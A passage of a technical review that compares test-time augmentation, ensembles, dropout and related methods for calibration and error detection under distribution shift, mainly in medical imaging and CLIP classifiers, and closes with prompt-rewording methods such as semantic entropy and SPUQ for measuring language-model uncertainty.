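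Suppose a classifier gives melanoma a probability of 0.6 from the original photograph and 0.3 from the augmented copies together, and $\omega$ can be at most 0.8. Setting $\omega$ to 0.8 would lower the probability of melanoma to 0.36 and reverse the diagnosis. Lowering $\omega$ to 0.33 gives 0.501, which keeps the diagnosis of melanoma but with almost no confidence, so a clinic that refers doubtful cases would refer this one.

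One version, V-ATTA, has one weight for each type of alteration. The other, M-ATTA, has one for each combination of type and class, so with four types and 100 classes it has 400 weights instead of four. M-ATTA did better than V-ATTA on the validation images used for fitting but worse on the CIFAR test images, which Conde and colleagues take as a sign of overfitting.

They tested a single ResNet-50 under two distribution shifts. For CIFAR-10, they added random noise and blur to the test images. For aerial images of land, they replaced the test set with 1,000 images from another dataset, keeping only the ten classes the two datasets share. The table shows the expected calibration error (ECE).

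| Method | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10 with noise and blur | Aerial images | Aerial images, other collection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 0.037 | 0.313 | 0.031 | 0.306 |
| Temperature scaling | 0.012 | 0.224 | 0.030 | 0.200 |
| Isotonic regression | 0.007 | 0.200 | 0.016 | 0.239 |
| M-ATTA | 0.009 | 0.206 | 0.023 | 0.206 |
| V-ATTA | 0.013 | 0.205 | 0.022 | 0.190 |

On the corrupted CIFAR-10 images, V-ATTA and M-ATTA both beat temperature scaling but did slightly worse than isotonic regression, which needs no augmented copies. On the new aerial images, V-ATTA was best and M-ATTA was slightly worse than temperature scaling. These differences are much smaller than the effect of the shift. V-ATTA's ECE on the aerial images was 0.010 lower than temperature scaling's, while the shift to those images raised V-ATTA's ECE by 0.168.

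Augmentation does better when measured by Brier score. M-ATTA had the best score on corrupted CIFAR-10 (0.222, against 0.228 for isotonic regression and 0.245 for temperature scaling), and V-ATTA had the best on the new aerial images (0.252, against 0.262 for temperature scaling). All of these methods keep the classifier's original answers, so the improvement must come from the confidence values. Since M-ATTA has a better Brier score than isotonic regression but a slightly worse ECE, the augmented copies probably helped separate right answers from wrong ones.

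The augmented copies gave no such advantage on images that belonged to none of a network's classes. Conde and colleagues gave aerial images to the CIFAR-10 network and CIFAR-10 images to the aerial network, then measured the entropy of the predictions, which should be high for such images. Their methods raised entropy about as much as temperature scaling did, and isotonic regression raised it most.

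### Missing comparisons

Neither Hekler and colleagues nor Conde and colleagues compare their methods with a deep ensemble, which was usually the strongest method under shift in the benchmark by Ovadia and colleagues. Both sets of results support using altered copies of an image with a network that a clinic already has. They don't show whether a developer who can run five passes per image should run one network on five altered copies or run five networks.

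Another worry is that some corruptions resemble the alterations. Hekler and colleagues change the brightness of their copies and warp them slightly, and their 19 corruptions include brightness changes and elastic stretching. A shift that the copies imitate is an easy case, and a new camera may not produce one. But the overlap can't explain all of the benefit, because the copies also helped with types of noise that don't resemble any of the alterations. The noise and blur that Conde and colleagues used also don't resemble their alterations, which were flips, crops, and changes in brightness and contrast.

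Both studies also used fairly old convolutional networks and needed labelled images. Hekler and colleagues found that a tenth of their validation set was nearly enough for temperature scaling with TTA, whereas isotonic regression became much worse with so few labels. A clinic with few labelled photographs would therefore do better with temperature scaling.

### Altering the validation pictures instead

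Fitting a calibrator to photographs from Barcelona doesn't show how much confidence to remove in Sydney. But a developer can degrade labelled Barcelona photographs until the network makes more mistakes, and fit the calibrator to those. Salvador, Voleti and colleagues (2021) do this in *Frustratingly Easy Uncertainty Estimation for Distribution Shift* by pixelating the validation images at five strengths, which gives six labelled sets including the originals.

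The simpler method, Surrogate Temperature Scaling, fits one temperature to all six sets. Surrogate Adaptive Calibration fits a separate temperature to each set. It then measures the network's average confidence on a batch of new, unlabelled pictures and uses the temperature from the set with the closest average. A batch of 100 pictures was enough. Both methods need only one pass for each new picture, so they take less computation in use than TTA.

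Salvador and colleagues took more care to avoid overlap between training and test images. They removed pixelation from the test corruptions, along with the brightness, contrast and saturation changes used in training. On the remaining corruptions, both methods had lower ECE than ordinary temperature scaling and two methods designed for shift, with the largest gains under strong corruption. The table gives the ECE under shifts other than image corruption. ImageNet-V2 is a later collection of similar photographs, ImageNet-Sketch consists of drawings, and Office-Home mixes artworks, clip art, product pictures and ordinary photographs.

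| Method | ImageNet-V2 | ImageNet-Sketch | Office-Home, average |
|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 0.088 | 0.223 | 0.140 |
| Temperature scaling | 0.048 | 0.161 | 0.139 |
| Surrogate Temperature Scaling | 0.047 | 0.159 | 0.125 |
| Surrogate Adaptive Calibration | 0.044 | 0.107 | 0.143 |

Choosing a temperature to suit the batch helped a great deal on sketches but not on Office-Home. The method detects shift only through a fall in average confidence, so it fails if the network's confidence stays high while its accuracy falls, which may have happened on Office-Home. In four of the twelve Office-Home shifts, Surrogate Adaptive Calibration had the same ECE as ordinary temperature scaling, presumably because it chose the unpixelated set. In one of these, from artworks to clip art, the ECE stayed at 0.281.

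A developer could combine test-time augmentation (TTA) with altered validation images by fitting the calibrator to predictions averaged over augmented copies of each altered image. Neither Hekler and colleagues nor Salvador and colleagues tested this combination.

### Vision-language classifiers

Many newer classifiers start from CLIP, a model trained to match images with text. To classify an image, CLIP compares it with a short text prompt for each class, such as "a photo of a dog", and turns the similarities into probabilities. This is called "zero-shot" classification because it needs no labelled examples of the classes.

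Recent research on CLIP often uses altered copies to change the model. (The abbreviation TTA usually stands for test-time adaptation in this literature. *Respect Your Zero-Shot Uncertainty*, for example, covers adaptation methods based on stored examples or adjusted logits as well as altered copies.) 

*Bridging the Confidence Gap* (Liang, Liang and colleagues, 2026) describes in detail a classic method of this kind, test-time prompt tuning. The method makes 64 versions of an image, keeps the roughly one-tenth with the most confident predictions, and averages their predictions. It then adjusts the prompt slightly to lower the entropy of that average and classifies the original image with the new prompt.

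Tuning makes CLIP slightly more accurate but much worse calibrated. Liang and colleagues found that, on average across 11 image datasets, it raised accuracy from 64.0% to 65.2% and expected calibration error (ECE) from 0.043 to 0.113. On a dataset of satellite images, accuracy rose by less than one point while ECE rose from 0.071 to 0.202. Calibration improved slightly on one dataset of everyday objects. *Prompting without Panic* (2025) reports a similar average ECE of 0.117 after tuning, across 15 datasets.

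Choi, Jang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Test-Time Prompt Tuning Objective from the Perspective of Calibration*, trace the overconfidence to the goal of lowering entropy. Copies of the earlier photograph gave melanoma probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.4. This disagreement is a reason for doubt, and a perturbation signal would report it, but prompt tuning is designed to remove it and would push the average of 0.7 towards 1.

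Choi and colleagues instead move the prediction for the original image towards the average prediction over the augmented copies, by minimizing the KL divergence between the two. Confidence can rise when the copies agree confidently, and stays moderate when they conflict. Over ten datasets, this method had an ECE of 0.037, compared with 0.117 for ordinary tuning and 0.047 for CLIP without tuning. It also had the highest accuracy of the three, at 65.7%.

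Liang and colleagues keep the usual tuning and correct the confidence afterwards. In a trial, they kept the tuned model's answer but attached the untuned model's confidence to it, which lowered the ECE considerably. Their full method uses no labels and finds a temperature for each picture that brings the tuned confidence close to the untuned confidence on the selected copies. They also average predictions over copies, which is closer to ordinary TTA. Averaging alone raised accuracy but could disrupt calibration, so they apply the temperature first. On four shifted versions of ImageNet, including artworks and sketches, the combination lowered the ECE from 0.119 with ordinary tuning to 0.054 and raised accuracy from 60.7% to 63.0%.

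Other fixes change where tuning starts or what it penalizes. *Improving Calibration in Test-Time Prompt Tuning for Vision-Language Models* (2026) starts from prompts near which the training loss changes only gradually, and reports better calibration and accuracy. *D-TPT* (2025) adds a penalty during tuning. On four shifted versions of ImageNet, its accuracy was 0.68 percentage points higher than untuned CLIP's, and its ECE was 1.10 points lower.

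Most of the corrections that Liang and colleagues compared only brought the ECE back to about the level of untuned CLIP. Their own correction depends on untuned CLIP's confidence being well calibrated, but untuned CLIP's ECE varied from 0.020 on ImageNet to 0.082 on a collection of textures. *Training-Free Active Test-Time Adaptation for Vision-Language Models* (2026) warns that if shift has made the original model poorly calibrated, adapting it with its own confidence or entropy can reinforce wrong predictions. A clinic would therefore need its own labelled photographs to check CLIP's confidence before using that confidence to correct anything else.

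## Augmentation, ensembles and Bayesian methods compared on the same data

Most studies that compare test-time augmentation (TTA) with an ensemble on the same shifted images use medical images. The ensemble usually does slightly better in these studies, but the ranking varies with the hospital, the score and the task.

### From Dutch hospitals to a Swedish one

Pathologists examine thin slices of lymph node to check whether breast cancer has spread. A scanned slice is too large for a network to process at once, so programs cut it into small squares, called patches, and classify each one as tumour or healthy. Pocevičiūtė and colleagues trained five networks of the same design to do this, using slides from two medical centres in the Netherlands. They tested the networks on 40,940 patches from other slides in the same collection, and on 39,354 patches from 114 slides made at a medical centre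 in Sweden.

They compared how well three methods detected wrong classifications: an ensemble of the five networks, one network with 50 altered copies of each patch, and one network with 50 runs of Monte Carlo dropout. Their tables give a single classification accuracy for all the methods, so they apparently scored every method on the same network's errors. That makes the AUROCs easier to compare than in studies where each method is scored on its own classification errors.

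The shift was mild, since the AUROC for telling tumour from healthy patches fell only from 0.975 to 0.968. The table gives the AUROC for detecting the network's errors, using a probability threshold of 0.5 to label a patch as tumour.

| Score | Dutch slides, ensemble | Dutch slides, TTA | Swedish slides, ensemble | Swedish slides, TTA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain confidence of one network | 0.798 | 0.798 | 0.779 | 0.779 |
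| Averaged confidence | 0.818 | 0.807 | 0.791 | 0.788 |
| Variance | 0.824 | 0.812 | 0.768 | 0.764 |
| Mutual information | 0.828 | 0.816 | 0.769 | 0.768 |

On the Swedish slides, averaged confidence from TTA came within 0.003 of the ensemble. This gap could easily disappear or reverse on another set of slides, because there were only 114 slides and patches from the same slide resemble each other. TTA's lead over plain confidence is also small, given that it requires 49 extra passes per patch.

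The spread measures did best on the Dutch slides but fell below plain confidence on the Swedish ones. A laboratory that chose its score on Dutch data would have picked mutual information, but plain confidence would have worked better in Sweden. The one exception came when the threshold for "tumour" was lowered to 0.1. Mutual information from TTA then scored 0.719 on the Swedish slides, slightly above plain confidence (0.712) but below averaged confidence (0.724).

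The Swedish figures are inconsistent, so the collapse of spread under shift needs support from other data. With two classes, predictive entropy and averaged confidence rank patches identically, so their AUROCs must match. They do on the Dutch slides, but on the Swedish slides TTA's AUROC is 0.761 with entropy and 0.788 with averaged confidence. At least one of those figures must come from a different calculation, and the mismatch is larger than the gap between averaged confidence and either spread measure.

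Dropout did badly everywhere, with an AUROC of 0.622 on the Swedish slides even when scored by averaged confidence. It did better in a similar study by Thagaard, Hauberg and colleagues (2020), *Can you trust predictive uncertainty under real dataset shifts in digital pathology?*, which also placed a single dropout layer just before the output. They trained on slides from several hospitals and tested on slides from a new one. Error detection reached 0.823 for an ensemble of five, 0.798 for dropout and 0.777 for a plain network. They did not test TTA, and they scored each method on its own errors.

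Thagaard and colleagues also tested a larger shift, to colon cancer that had spread to lymph nodes. The ensemble's lead in error detection shrank to 0.786 against 0.767. Its ECE rose from 0.6% on the new hospital's breast cancer slides to 7.5% on the colon cancer slides, where the plain network's was 11.8% and dropout's was 13.3%.

### A rare kind of tumour

Pocevičiūtė and colleagues also used the Swedish slides to test subpopulation shift. About 70% of breast cancers are ductal and about 10% are lobular, which pathologists find harder to see. The researchers built a test set for each type, with 3,480 tumour patches of that type and the same 3,480 healthy patches.

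| Test set | Accuracy | Error detection, ensemble | Error detection, TTA | Error detection, plain confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ductal | 93.9% | 0.842 | 0.842 | 0.829 |
| Lobular | 82.3% | 0.678 | 0.669 | 0.663 |

The network made almost three times as many errors on the lobular set, and every score was much worse at detecting them. At a threshold of 0.1, which gave the highest accuracy on the lobular set, the three scores fell to between 0.57 and 0.60.

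The study's abstract reports that uncertainty estimates detected "between 70 and 90% of the mispredictions", which seems to treat AUROCs as percentages of errors caught. The share of mispredictions a pathologist would catch depends on how many patches she re-examines.

### Five clinics and three scanners

Mehrtens and colleagues used 50 slides from five Dutch clinics and divided the clinics in two ways. For the weak shift, they trained on three clinics that between them had all three scanner models, and tested on two others that used one of those models. For the strong shift, they trained on three clinics that used the same scanner model and tested on two that used different models.

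They trained every method five times. The ensembles had five members, while TTA, dropout and variational inference used ten samples per tile. TTA applied the crops, quarter turns and colour changes used in training. They also combined five-member ensembles with TTA, dropout or variational inference.

The table gives the area under the accuracy-reject curve, with tiles removed in order of averaged confidence. The curve uses balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracies on tumour and healthy tiles. "Familiar" means held-out slides from the training clinics.

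| Method | Weak shift, familiar | Weak shift, new clinics | Strong shift, familiar | Strong shift, new clinics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain network | 0.911 | 0.938 | 0.906 | 0.940 |
| Ensemble | 0.917 | 0.935 | 0.918 | 0.964 |
| TTA | 0.920 | 0.931 | 0.932 | 0.961 |
| Ensemble with TTA | 0.905 | 0.928 | 0.933 | 0.955 |
| Dropout | 0.912 | 0.947 | 0.886 | 0.961 |
| Ensemble with dropout | 0.913 | 0.949 | 0.905 | 0.963 |
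| Variational inference | 0.916 | 0.947 | 0.895 | 0.964 |
| Ensemble with variational inference | 0.918 | 0.946 | 0.896 | 0.974 |

Every method scores higher on the new clinics' slides because some contain unusually large tumours, which fill whole tiles and are easy to classify. The figures are therefore comparable only within a column.

In the strong-shift split, the two TTA methods led clearly on familiar clinics. On new clinics, TTA still beat the plain network but fell behind the ordinary ensemble and both versions of variational inference. In the weak-shift split, TTA ranked first on familiar clinics but fell below the plain network on new ones. That gap is small relative to the standard deviation of TTA's results on the new clinics, which was 0.017 over the five training runs.

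Results also differed widely between the new clinics, which the average doesn't show. At one of the two clinics in the strong-shift test, TTA scored 0.970 and the ensemble 0.972. At the other, TTA scored 0.897, barely above the plain network's 0.893, while the ensemble reached 0.932. A hospital considering TTA can't know beforehand which of the two clinics it will resemble.

TTA's accuracy also rose least consistently as tiles were rejected. Under the weak shift, its accuracy on new clinics stopped improving once more than half of the tiles were rejected, so some of its errors must have been among its most confident answers. For most methods, the largest gain came from rejecting the first fifth of the tiles, which is also a more realistic workload for a pathologist than half or more.

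Ranking by variance instead of averaged confidence lowered TTA's result at the harder new clinic from 0.897 to 0.877, and the ensemble's only from 0.932 to 0.928. These drops support the Swedish finding that spread is the weaker score for detecting errors under shift, and they don't depend on the inconsistent figures.

Calibration gave a different order again. The table shows the median ECE over the slides.

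| Method | Weak shift, familiar | Weak shift, new clinics | Strong shift, familiar | Strong shift, new clinics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain network | 0.0259 | 0.0315 | 0.0175 | 0.0378 |
| Ensemble | 0.0218 | 0.0308 | 0.0142 | 0.0385 |
| TTA | 0.0186 | 0.0303 | 0.0162 | 0.0582 |
| Ensemble with TTA | 0.0193 | 0.0292 | 0.0161 | 0.0570 |
| Dropout | 0.0215 | 0.0318 | 0.0139 | 0.0470 |
| Variational inference | 0.0208 | 0.0319 | 0.0171 | 0.0493 |

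Mehrtens and colleagues write that the plain network and its ensemble had the best calibration under both shifts, but their figures support this only for the strong shift. Under the weak shift, the two TTA methods had slightly lower ECE, although the differences are smaller than the variation between training runs.

Under the strong shift, TTA's ECE was about 1.5 times the plain network's, whereas Hekler and colleagues had found lower ECE with TTA on corrupted CIFAR-100 images. Perhaps the network here wasn't already overconfident and averaging made it underconfident, but ECE doesn't distinguish overconfidence from underconfidence.

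### Whether TTA measures aleatoric or epistemic uncertainty

Researchers have disagreed about which kind of uncertainty TTA measures, and the answer should affect what a clinic uses it for. Ayhan and Berens, and later Wang and colleagues, interpreted TTA as capturing aleatoric uncertainty, while Hu and colleagues proposed in 2019 that it captures epistemic uncertainty. Kahl and colleagues addressed the question with both an argument and a test.

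Their argument starts with a network that fits its training data perfectly, including altered copies of each image, so the mutual information over the copies of any training image is zero. Suppose the altered copies of a new image produce different outputs. Labelling that image, adding it and its copies to the training data and retraining the network to a perfect fit would remove the differences. More data removes this uncertainty, so it is epistemic on the usual definition.

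If an image is ambiguous, however, and experts disagree about where a blurred lump ends, a well-trained network should give the pixels at the lump's edge a probability near one half on every copy. This uncertainty raises the average entropy of the individual outputs, so Kahl and colleagues treat that average as a measure of aleatoric uncertainty.

They tested this on segmentation, in which a network labels every pixel of an image. For aleatoric uncertainty, they checked whether the map of uncertain pixels correlated with a map of where human annotators disagreed. For epistemic uncertainty, they checked whether the score could be used to distinguish between familiar images and images from a shifted source.

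The comparison used three kinds of data. The first was artificial and showed spheres with blurred edges, which three simulated annotators drew differently. The second was lung scans in which four annotators outlined each small lump, and the shift was either from solid to non-solid lumps or from benign to malignant ones. The third used driving scenes from the computer game GTA5 as familiar data and photographs of real streets as shifted data. The researchers made this third set ambiguous by randomly relabelling some objects, such as cars and pavements.

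On the artificial data, average entropy over the altered copies correlated with annotator disagreement at 0.82, compared with 0.54 for mutual information. On familiar driving scenes, the correlations were 0.26 for average entropy and −0.16 for mutual information. Mutual information was much better at recognizing real streets, with an AUROC of 0.94 compared with 0.67 for average entropy.

Aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty separated less cleanly on the lung scans. Under the shift from benign to malignant lumps, average entropy and mutual information correlated with the annotators' disagreement at 0.42 and 0.35. When each image's score came from its most uncertain region, the two measures detected malignant lumps almost equally well, at 0.87 and 0.86. Kahl and colleagues conclude that test-time augmentation is best suited to estimating epistemic uncertainty, but that a clean separation should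 not be assumed on real data.

Even if disagreement between copies reveals that an image is unfamiliar, agreement doesn't show that it is familiar, as the blue-tinted Sydney photographs illustrate.

### Recognizing a shift and finding the errors

Kahl and colleagues also tested whether each score could find the images the network had segmented badly. They compared TTA with an ensemble of five, ten runs of dropout, and plain confidence. The table gives the results for the driving scenes, where each image's score is the sum of its pixel scores. Remaining error is 100 times the area under a curve of segmentation error as the system keeps more of the uncertain images, and lower values are better.

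| Score | Recognizing real streets, AUROC | Remaining error on real streets |
|---|---|---|
| Plain confidence | 0.70 | 36.9 |
| Ensemble, average entropy | 0.67 | 35.5 |
| Ensemble, mutual information | 0.90 | 36.5 |
| TTA, average entropy | 0.67 | 36.4 |
| TTA, mutual information | 0.94 | 37.6 |
| Dropout, average entropy | 0.68 | 36.2 |
| Dropout, mutual information | 0.51 | 36.6 |

Mutual information from TTA was the best score for recognizing real streets but the worst for finding bad segmentations among them. A street scene can look unlike the game and still be easy to segment. On this data, mutual information is therefore the better score for detecting new conditions, while average entropy is better for choosing which images to check.

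The reverse held for non-solid nodules in lung scans, where mutual information from test-time augmentation (TTA) gave a remaining error of 33.5, compared with 36.3 for predictive entropy from TTA and 41.3 for plain confidence, with each image scored by its most uncertain region. The ensemble reached 38.2 with mutual information and 37.1 with predictive entropy. But the shifted test set contained only 20 nodules, and the results varied by several points between training runs.

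How pixel scores are combined into one score per image can matter as much as the method. On the driving scenes, the AUROC for identifying real streets using plain confidence was 0.70 when summing scores over the whole image, but 0.33, worse than guessing, when using only the most uncertain region. With mutual information from TTA, the AUROC hardly changed, at 0.94 and 0.93.

Across all their tasks, Kahl and colleagues found ensembles the most robust method and test-time augmentation (TTA) often an adequate, lightweight alternative. TTA is lightweight in training but not always in use, where it took four passes per driving scene and 16 per lung scan, compared with five for the ensemble.

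### A model that reads scans, doses and patient records

TTA can also make a model perform worse on patients from its own hospital. MacRae, van der Hoek and colleagues (2026), in *An evaluation of uncertainty quantification methods and measures*, tested four networks that predict outcomes after radiotherapy for head and neck cancer. Two predict side effects six months later, trouble swallowing and dry mouth. The other two predict whether patients will be alive after two years and whether the cancer will have stayed under control in the treated region.

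The networks that predict side effects take a 3D scan, a map of the radiation dose, outlines of organs, and facts about the patient such as age or smoking. The researchers retrained all four networks and compared ensembles of ten networks, 50 runs with dropout, and 50 altered copies of each input. They tested the side-effect networks on 241 patients and the other two on 85. The table gives the AUROC for predicting the outcome itself.

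| Method | Trouble swallowing | Dry mouth | Survival | Cancer control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain network | 0.88 | 0.72 | 0.71 | 0.58 |
| Ensemble | 0.87 | 0.72 | 0.73 | 0.57 |
| Dropout | 0.86 | 0.71 | 0.74 | 0.62 |
| TTA | 0.80 | 0.71 | 0.72 | 0.64 |

The fall from 0.88 to 0.80 is the only statistically significant change from the plain network. TTA had the highest figure for cancer control, but with 85 patients its confidence interval runs from 0.50 to 0.77.

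All the patients came from one hospital in Groningen, and those in the test sets did not differ significantly from those in the training sets. The result is therefore evidence about choosing alterations rather than about distribution shift. MacRae and colleagues suggest that the alterations were unsuitable for this mixture of inputs. Adding random noise to a scan imitates a noisy scanner, but adding it to a dose map is less realistic, and adding it to a patient's age makes no sense. According to Medeiros, TTA assumes that the average prediction over altered copies stays close to the prediction for the original. This assumption seems to fail for the swallowing network.

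The choice of score mattered again. For both side-effect networks, variance and mutual information from TTA did not rise and fall with the error rate as they should. Entropy rose and fell with the error rate for every method and all four outcomes. Here, entropy ranks patients in the same order as averaged confidence.

MacRae and colleagues attribute the erratic behaviour of mutual information to sampling noise, which has a large effect when a program subtracts one small entropy from another. There may be a further reason. With two classes and small differences between copies, expanding the entropy around the average probability $\bar p$ gives

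$$I \approx \frac{\text{Var}}{2\,\bar p\,(1-\bar p)}$$

The denominator shrinks as $\bar p$ approaches 0 or 1, so mutual information magnifies small differences between confident predictions. Two copies with probabilities of 0.97 and 0.99 have about the same mutual information as two with 0.565 and 0.635, although the second pair is 3.5 times as far apart and much closer to 0.5. A doctor who used mutual information to pick out doubtful cases would rank a patient with the first pair of predictions about as doubtful as a patient with the second.

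### Other comparisons outside medicine

The comparison on driving scenes is useful because it includes test-time augmentation (TTA). Several 2026 studies outside medicine compare only ensembles and Bayesian methods, but they also find that the ranking depends on the model and the shift.

*Predictive Uncertainty for Neural CAE Surrogates* (2026) covers networks that replace slow engineering simulations of car bodies. After training on cars with a sloping rear, the networks predicted results for saloons, which have a separate boot, and for estate cars. An ensemble recognized the estates with an AUROC of 0.883, compared with 0.650 for dropout. On the saloons, a smaller change of shape, the ensemble reached 0.562 and dropout 0.451, so neither was reliably better than chance. For both methods and for a Gaussian process, prediction error changed more than the uncertainty did.

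A network's design can determine whether its uncertainty responds to shift at all. *Monte Carlo Stochastic Depth for Uncertainty Estimation in Deep Learning* (2026) tests a method that skips random layers, which did about as well as dropout under shift. When the test images changed from ordinary photographs to tattoos, one object detector lost about 76% of its precision and its entropy nearly doubled, from 0.796 to 1.569. Another lost 69%, but its entropy barely moved, so an operator monitoring entropy would probably have missed the failure.

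BatchEnsemble, which needs less compute than a deep ensemble, can give better uncertainty estimates on tabular data. On one of three datasets in *Evaluating Prediction Uncertainty Estimates from BatchEnsemble* (2026), it beat a deep ensemble and dropout on every measure of uncertainty under shift, although it did worse than the deep ensemble on CIFAR-10, an image dataset.

### Why the rankings differ

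Some of the disagreement comes from testing the scores on different tasks. On the driving scenes, the same score from the same altered copies was both the best and the worst, depending on whether the task was to recognize real streets or to find errors on them. Accuracy-reject curves are another source of disagreement, because they also improve when a method classifies more tiles correctly. TTA's lead on familiar clinics may come partly from better classification, since its balanced accuracy there was slightly higher than the plain network's.

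The alterations have to suit the shift as well as the data. Colour changes are probably useful when a new clinic stains its slides slightly differently, but they may not resemble the changes a new scanner introduces. That could explain why TTA performed about as well as the ensemble at one new clinic but not at the other, though nobody varied the alterations in these studies to test this.

How a program combines its predictions for the altered copies also matters. *Improving Calibration of Black-Box Radiology AI Using Test-Time Augmentation* compares several rules on scans for bleeding in the brain and blood clots in the lung. One rule, Max Weighting, left the model systematically overconfident about bleeding. A rule that both learned a weight for each alteration and mixed in the original prediction had lower ECE on both tasks than rules that did only one of these. An ordinary ensemble still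 had the best Brier score for bleeding.

Averaged confidence detected errors more reliably than spread on the Swedish slides, at the new clinics and in the radiotherapy study. The lung lump data are the main exception. A clinic with no labelled data from its own patients should therefore start with averaged confidence, and use spread only to recognize unfamiliar images, and only if it can test that use separately.

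The number of random copies also affects the spread of the outputs more than their average. If the outputs are roughly normally distributed, a standard deviation estimated from $T$ copies has a typical relative error of about $1/\sqrt{2(T-1)}$. Mehrtens and colleagues used ten copies, which gives an error of 24%, and Pocevičiūtė and colleagues used 50, which gives 10%. With ten copies, two tiles whose true standard deviations are 0.08 and 0.10 will often be ranked in the wrong order. Four copies were enough on the driving scenes, presumably because the shift there was so large.

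Some comparisons also make TTA look better by giving it more passes than the ensemble. On the Swedish slides, TTA nearly matched the ensemble but used ten times as many passes. A clinic that can run only five passes per photograph would probably do better with an ensemble of five networks than with TTA, if it can train them, as in the ImageNet results of Ashukha and colleagues.

In the table, TTA and dropout use averaged confidence unless the row lists another score. The figures are AUROCs unless the task column lists another measure.

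| Study | Shift | Task | Ranking, best first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thagaard and colleagues | New hospital | Detecting errors | Ensemble 0.823, dropout 0.798, plain 0.777 |
| Pocevičiūtė and colleagues | Dutch to Swedish hospital | Detecting errors | Ensemble 0.791, TTA 0.788, plain 0.779, dropout 0.622 |
| Pocevičiūtė and colleagues | Rare tumour type | Detecting errors | Ensemble 0.678, TTA 0.669, plain 0.663 |
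| Mehrtens and colleagues | New clinics, known scanner | Referring tiles (area under accuracy-reject curve) | Dropout and variational inference 0.947, plain 0.938, ensemble 0.935, TTA 0.931 |
| Mehrtens and colleagues | New clinics, new scanners | Referring tiles (area under accuracy-reject curve) | Ensemble and variational inference 0.964, TTA and dropout 0.961, plain 0.940 |
| Mehrtens and colleagues | New clinics, new scanners | Calibration (ECE, lower is better) | Plain 0.038, ensemble 0.039, dropout 0.047, variational inference 0.049, TTA 0.058 |
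| Kahl and colleagues | Game to real streets | Recognizing the shift, by mutual information | TTA 0.94, ensemble 0.90, plain confidence 0.70, dropout 0.51 |
| Kahl and colleagues | Game to real streets | Finding bad segmentations, by average entropy (remaining error, lower is better) | Ensemble 35.5, dropout 36.2, TTA 36.4, plain confidence 36.9 |
| MacRae and colleagues | None (same hospital) | Predicting trouble swallowing | Plain 0.88, ensemble 0.87, dropout 0.86, TTA 0.80 |

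## Rewording prompts to measure a language model's uncertainty

Rewording a question changes a language model's input without changing the correct answer, much as rotating or brightening a photo leaves its subject the same. For example, "Can a mole turn into melanoma?" and "Does melanoma ever develop from a mole?" should get the same answer. If the model answers yes to one and no to the other, a user can tell that at least one answer is wrong without knowing the correct one.

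To score a model's uncertainty, a program makes several versions of a prompt by rewording the question or changing the system message (the standing instructions a developer puts before the question). It runs the same model on every version, groups answers that have the same meaning, and calculates how much the answers agree.

Two features of language models complicate this method. Their answers are free text, so the method has to treat "Yes", "It can" and "This happens occasionally" as agreeing. Answers also vary when the prompt stays the same, because a model writes by randomly choosing one word or part of a word at a time, according to their probabilities. A setting called the sampling temperature controls this randomness, so answers hardly vary when it is near zero and vary more when it is high.

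### Semantic entropy

Semantic entropy uses only this random variation. The program sends one unchanged prompt several times and measures how the answers divide among different meanings. To group them, it uses a second, smaller model that judges whether one text implies another. Two answers belong together only if each implies the other. "Paris" implies "somewhere in France", but the reverse is false, so these two stay apart. Wang and Zhang (2026), in *A Systematic Evaluation of Black-Box Uncertainty Estimation Methods for Large Language Models*, give the score as

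$$U = -\sum_{k} p_k \log p_k$$

where $p_k$ is the share of answers in group $k$.

Suppose we ask a model where the Lumière brothers first showed their films to a paying audience (the correct answer is Paris), and we get five answers: "Paris", "It was Paris", "In Paris, France", "Lyon" and "The city of Lyon". If we treat each different wording as a different answer, the entropy is 2.32 bits, using base-two logarithms. If we group the answers by meaning, we get three for Paris and two for Lyon, and the entropy is 0.97 bits, which better describes the model's uncertainty.

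Semantic entropy is computed from repeated runs of the same prompt, so it is not a perturbation signal. It is the natural alternative to rewording because it takes about as many runs and needs no reworded prompts. Rewording could still catch errors that semantic entropy misses, since a model may give the same wrong answer every time it receives the same sentence.

### Disagreement between wordings and within them

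When prompts are reworded, the entropy decomposition used for altered images separates variation within wordings, measured by the average entropy, from variation between wordings, measured by the mutual information.

With two wordings of the Lumière question, the first might always yield Paris and the second always Lyon, or each wording might yield each city half the time.

| Answers | Total entropy | Within wordings | Between wordings |
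|---|---|---|---|
| First wording always Paris, second always Lyon | 1 bit | 0 | 1 bit |
| Each wording Paris half the time, Lyon half the time | 1 bit | 1 bit | 0 |

In the top row, semantic entropy computed from the first wording alone is zero, even though the model's answer depends entirely on the phrasing. In the bottom row, the entropy from the first wording is one bit, and rewording the prompt doesn't increase it.

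Telling these cases apart takes several answers per wording. With only one answer each, the entropy within every wording is always zero, so all the variation appears to come from the wording. Two answers each are still too few. In the bottom row, two answers to the same wording match half the time, so the measured entropy within wordings averages half a bit instead of one, and the program wrongly attributes the missing half bit to the phrasing. This error matters when a developer needs to know whether the model is sensitive to phrasing, but not when the program only has to give one overall warning.

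### SPUQ

The best-known rewording method is SPUQ, short for "sampling with perturbation for uncertainty quantification". Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *SPUQ*, designed it for commercial models that reveal only their answers. It starts from the original prompt $x_0$ and makes $k$ altered versions in one of three ways:

- ChatGPT rewords the question, producing all $k$ versions in a single call.
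- The program adds characters that carry almost no meaning, such as a line break or an extra question mark.
- The program replaces the system message with a similar one, for example "You are a friendly assistant", or leaves it empty.

The program can also change the sampling temperature. It then collects one answer from the original prompt, $y_0$, and one from each altered version, $y_1$ to $y_k$. The confidence in the original answer is the weighted average of its similarity to the others:

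$$c = \frac{\sum_{i=1}^{k} w_i\, s(y_0,y_i)}{\sum_{i=1}^{k} w_i}$$

Here $s$ measures how similar two texts are. For yes-or-no answers, it is 1 if they match and 0 otherwise. The weight $w_i$ is the similarity between the altered prompt and the original, so rewordings further from the original count for less. A second version of SPUQ instead averages the model's confidence in each answer, which makes it the closest analogue to averaged confidence for images.

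In one example, GPT-3 answered no to the question "Will Jay-Z reach the age of 60 before Kendrick Lamar?" with a likelihood of 92%. The right answer is yes, because Jay-Z is older. Across four rewordings of the question, GPT-3 answered yes twice and no twice, each time with a likelihood of at least 83%. Weighting these four answers equally gives a confidence of 50%, which is a much better indication than 92% that the original answer might be wrong.

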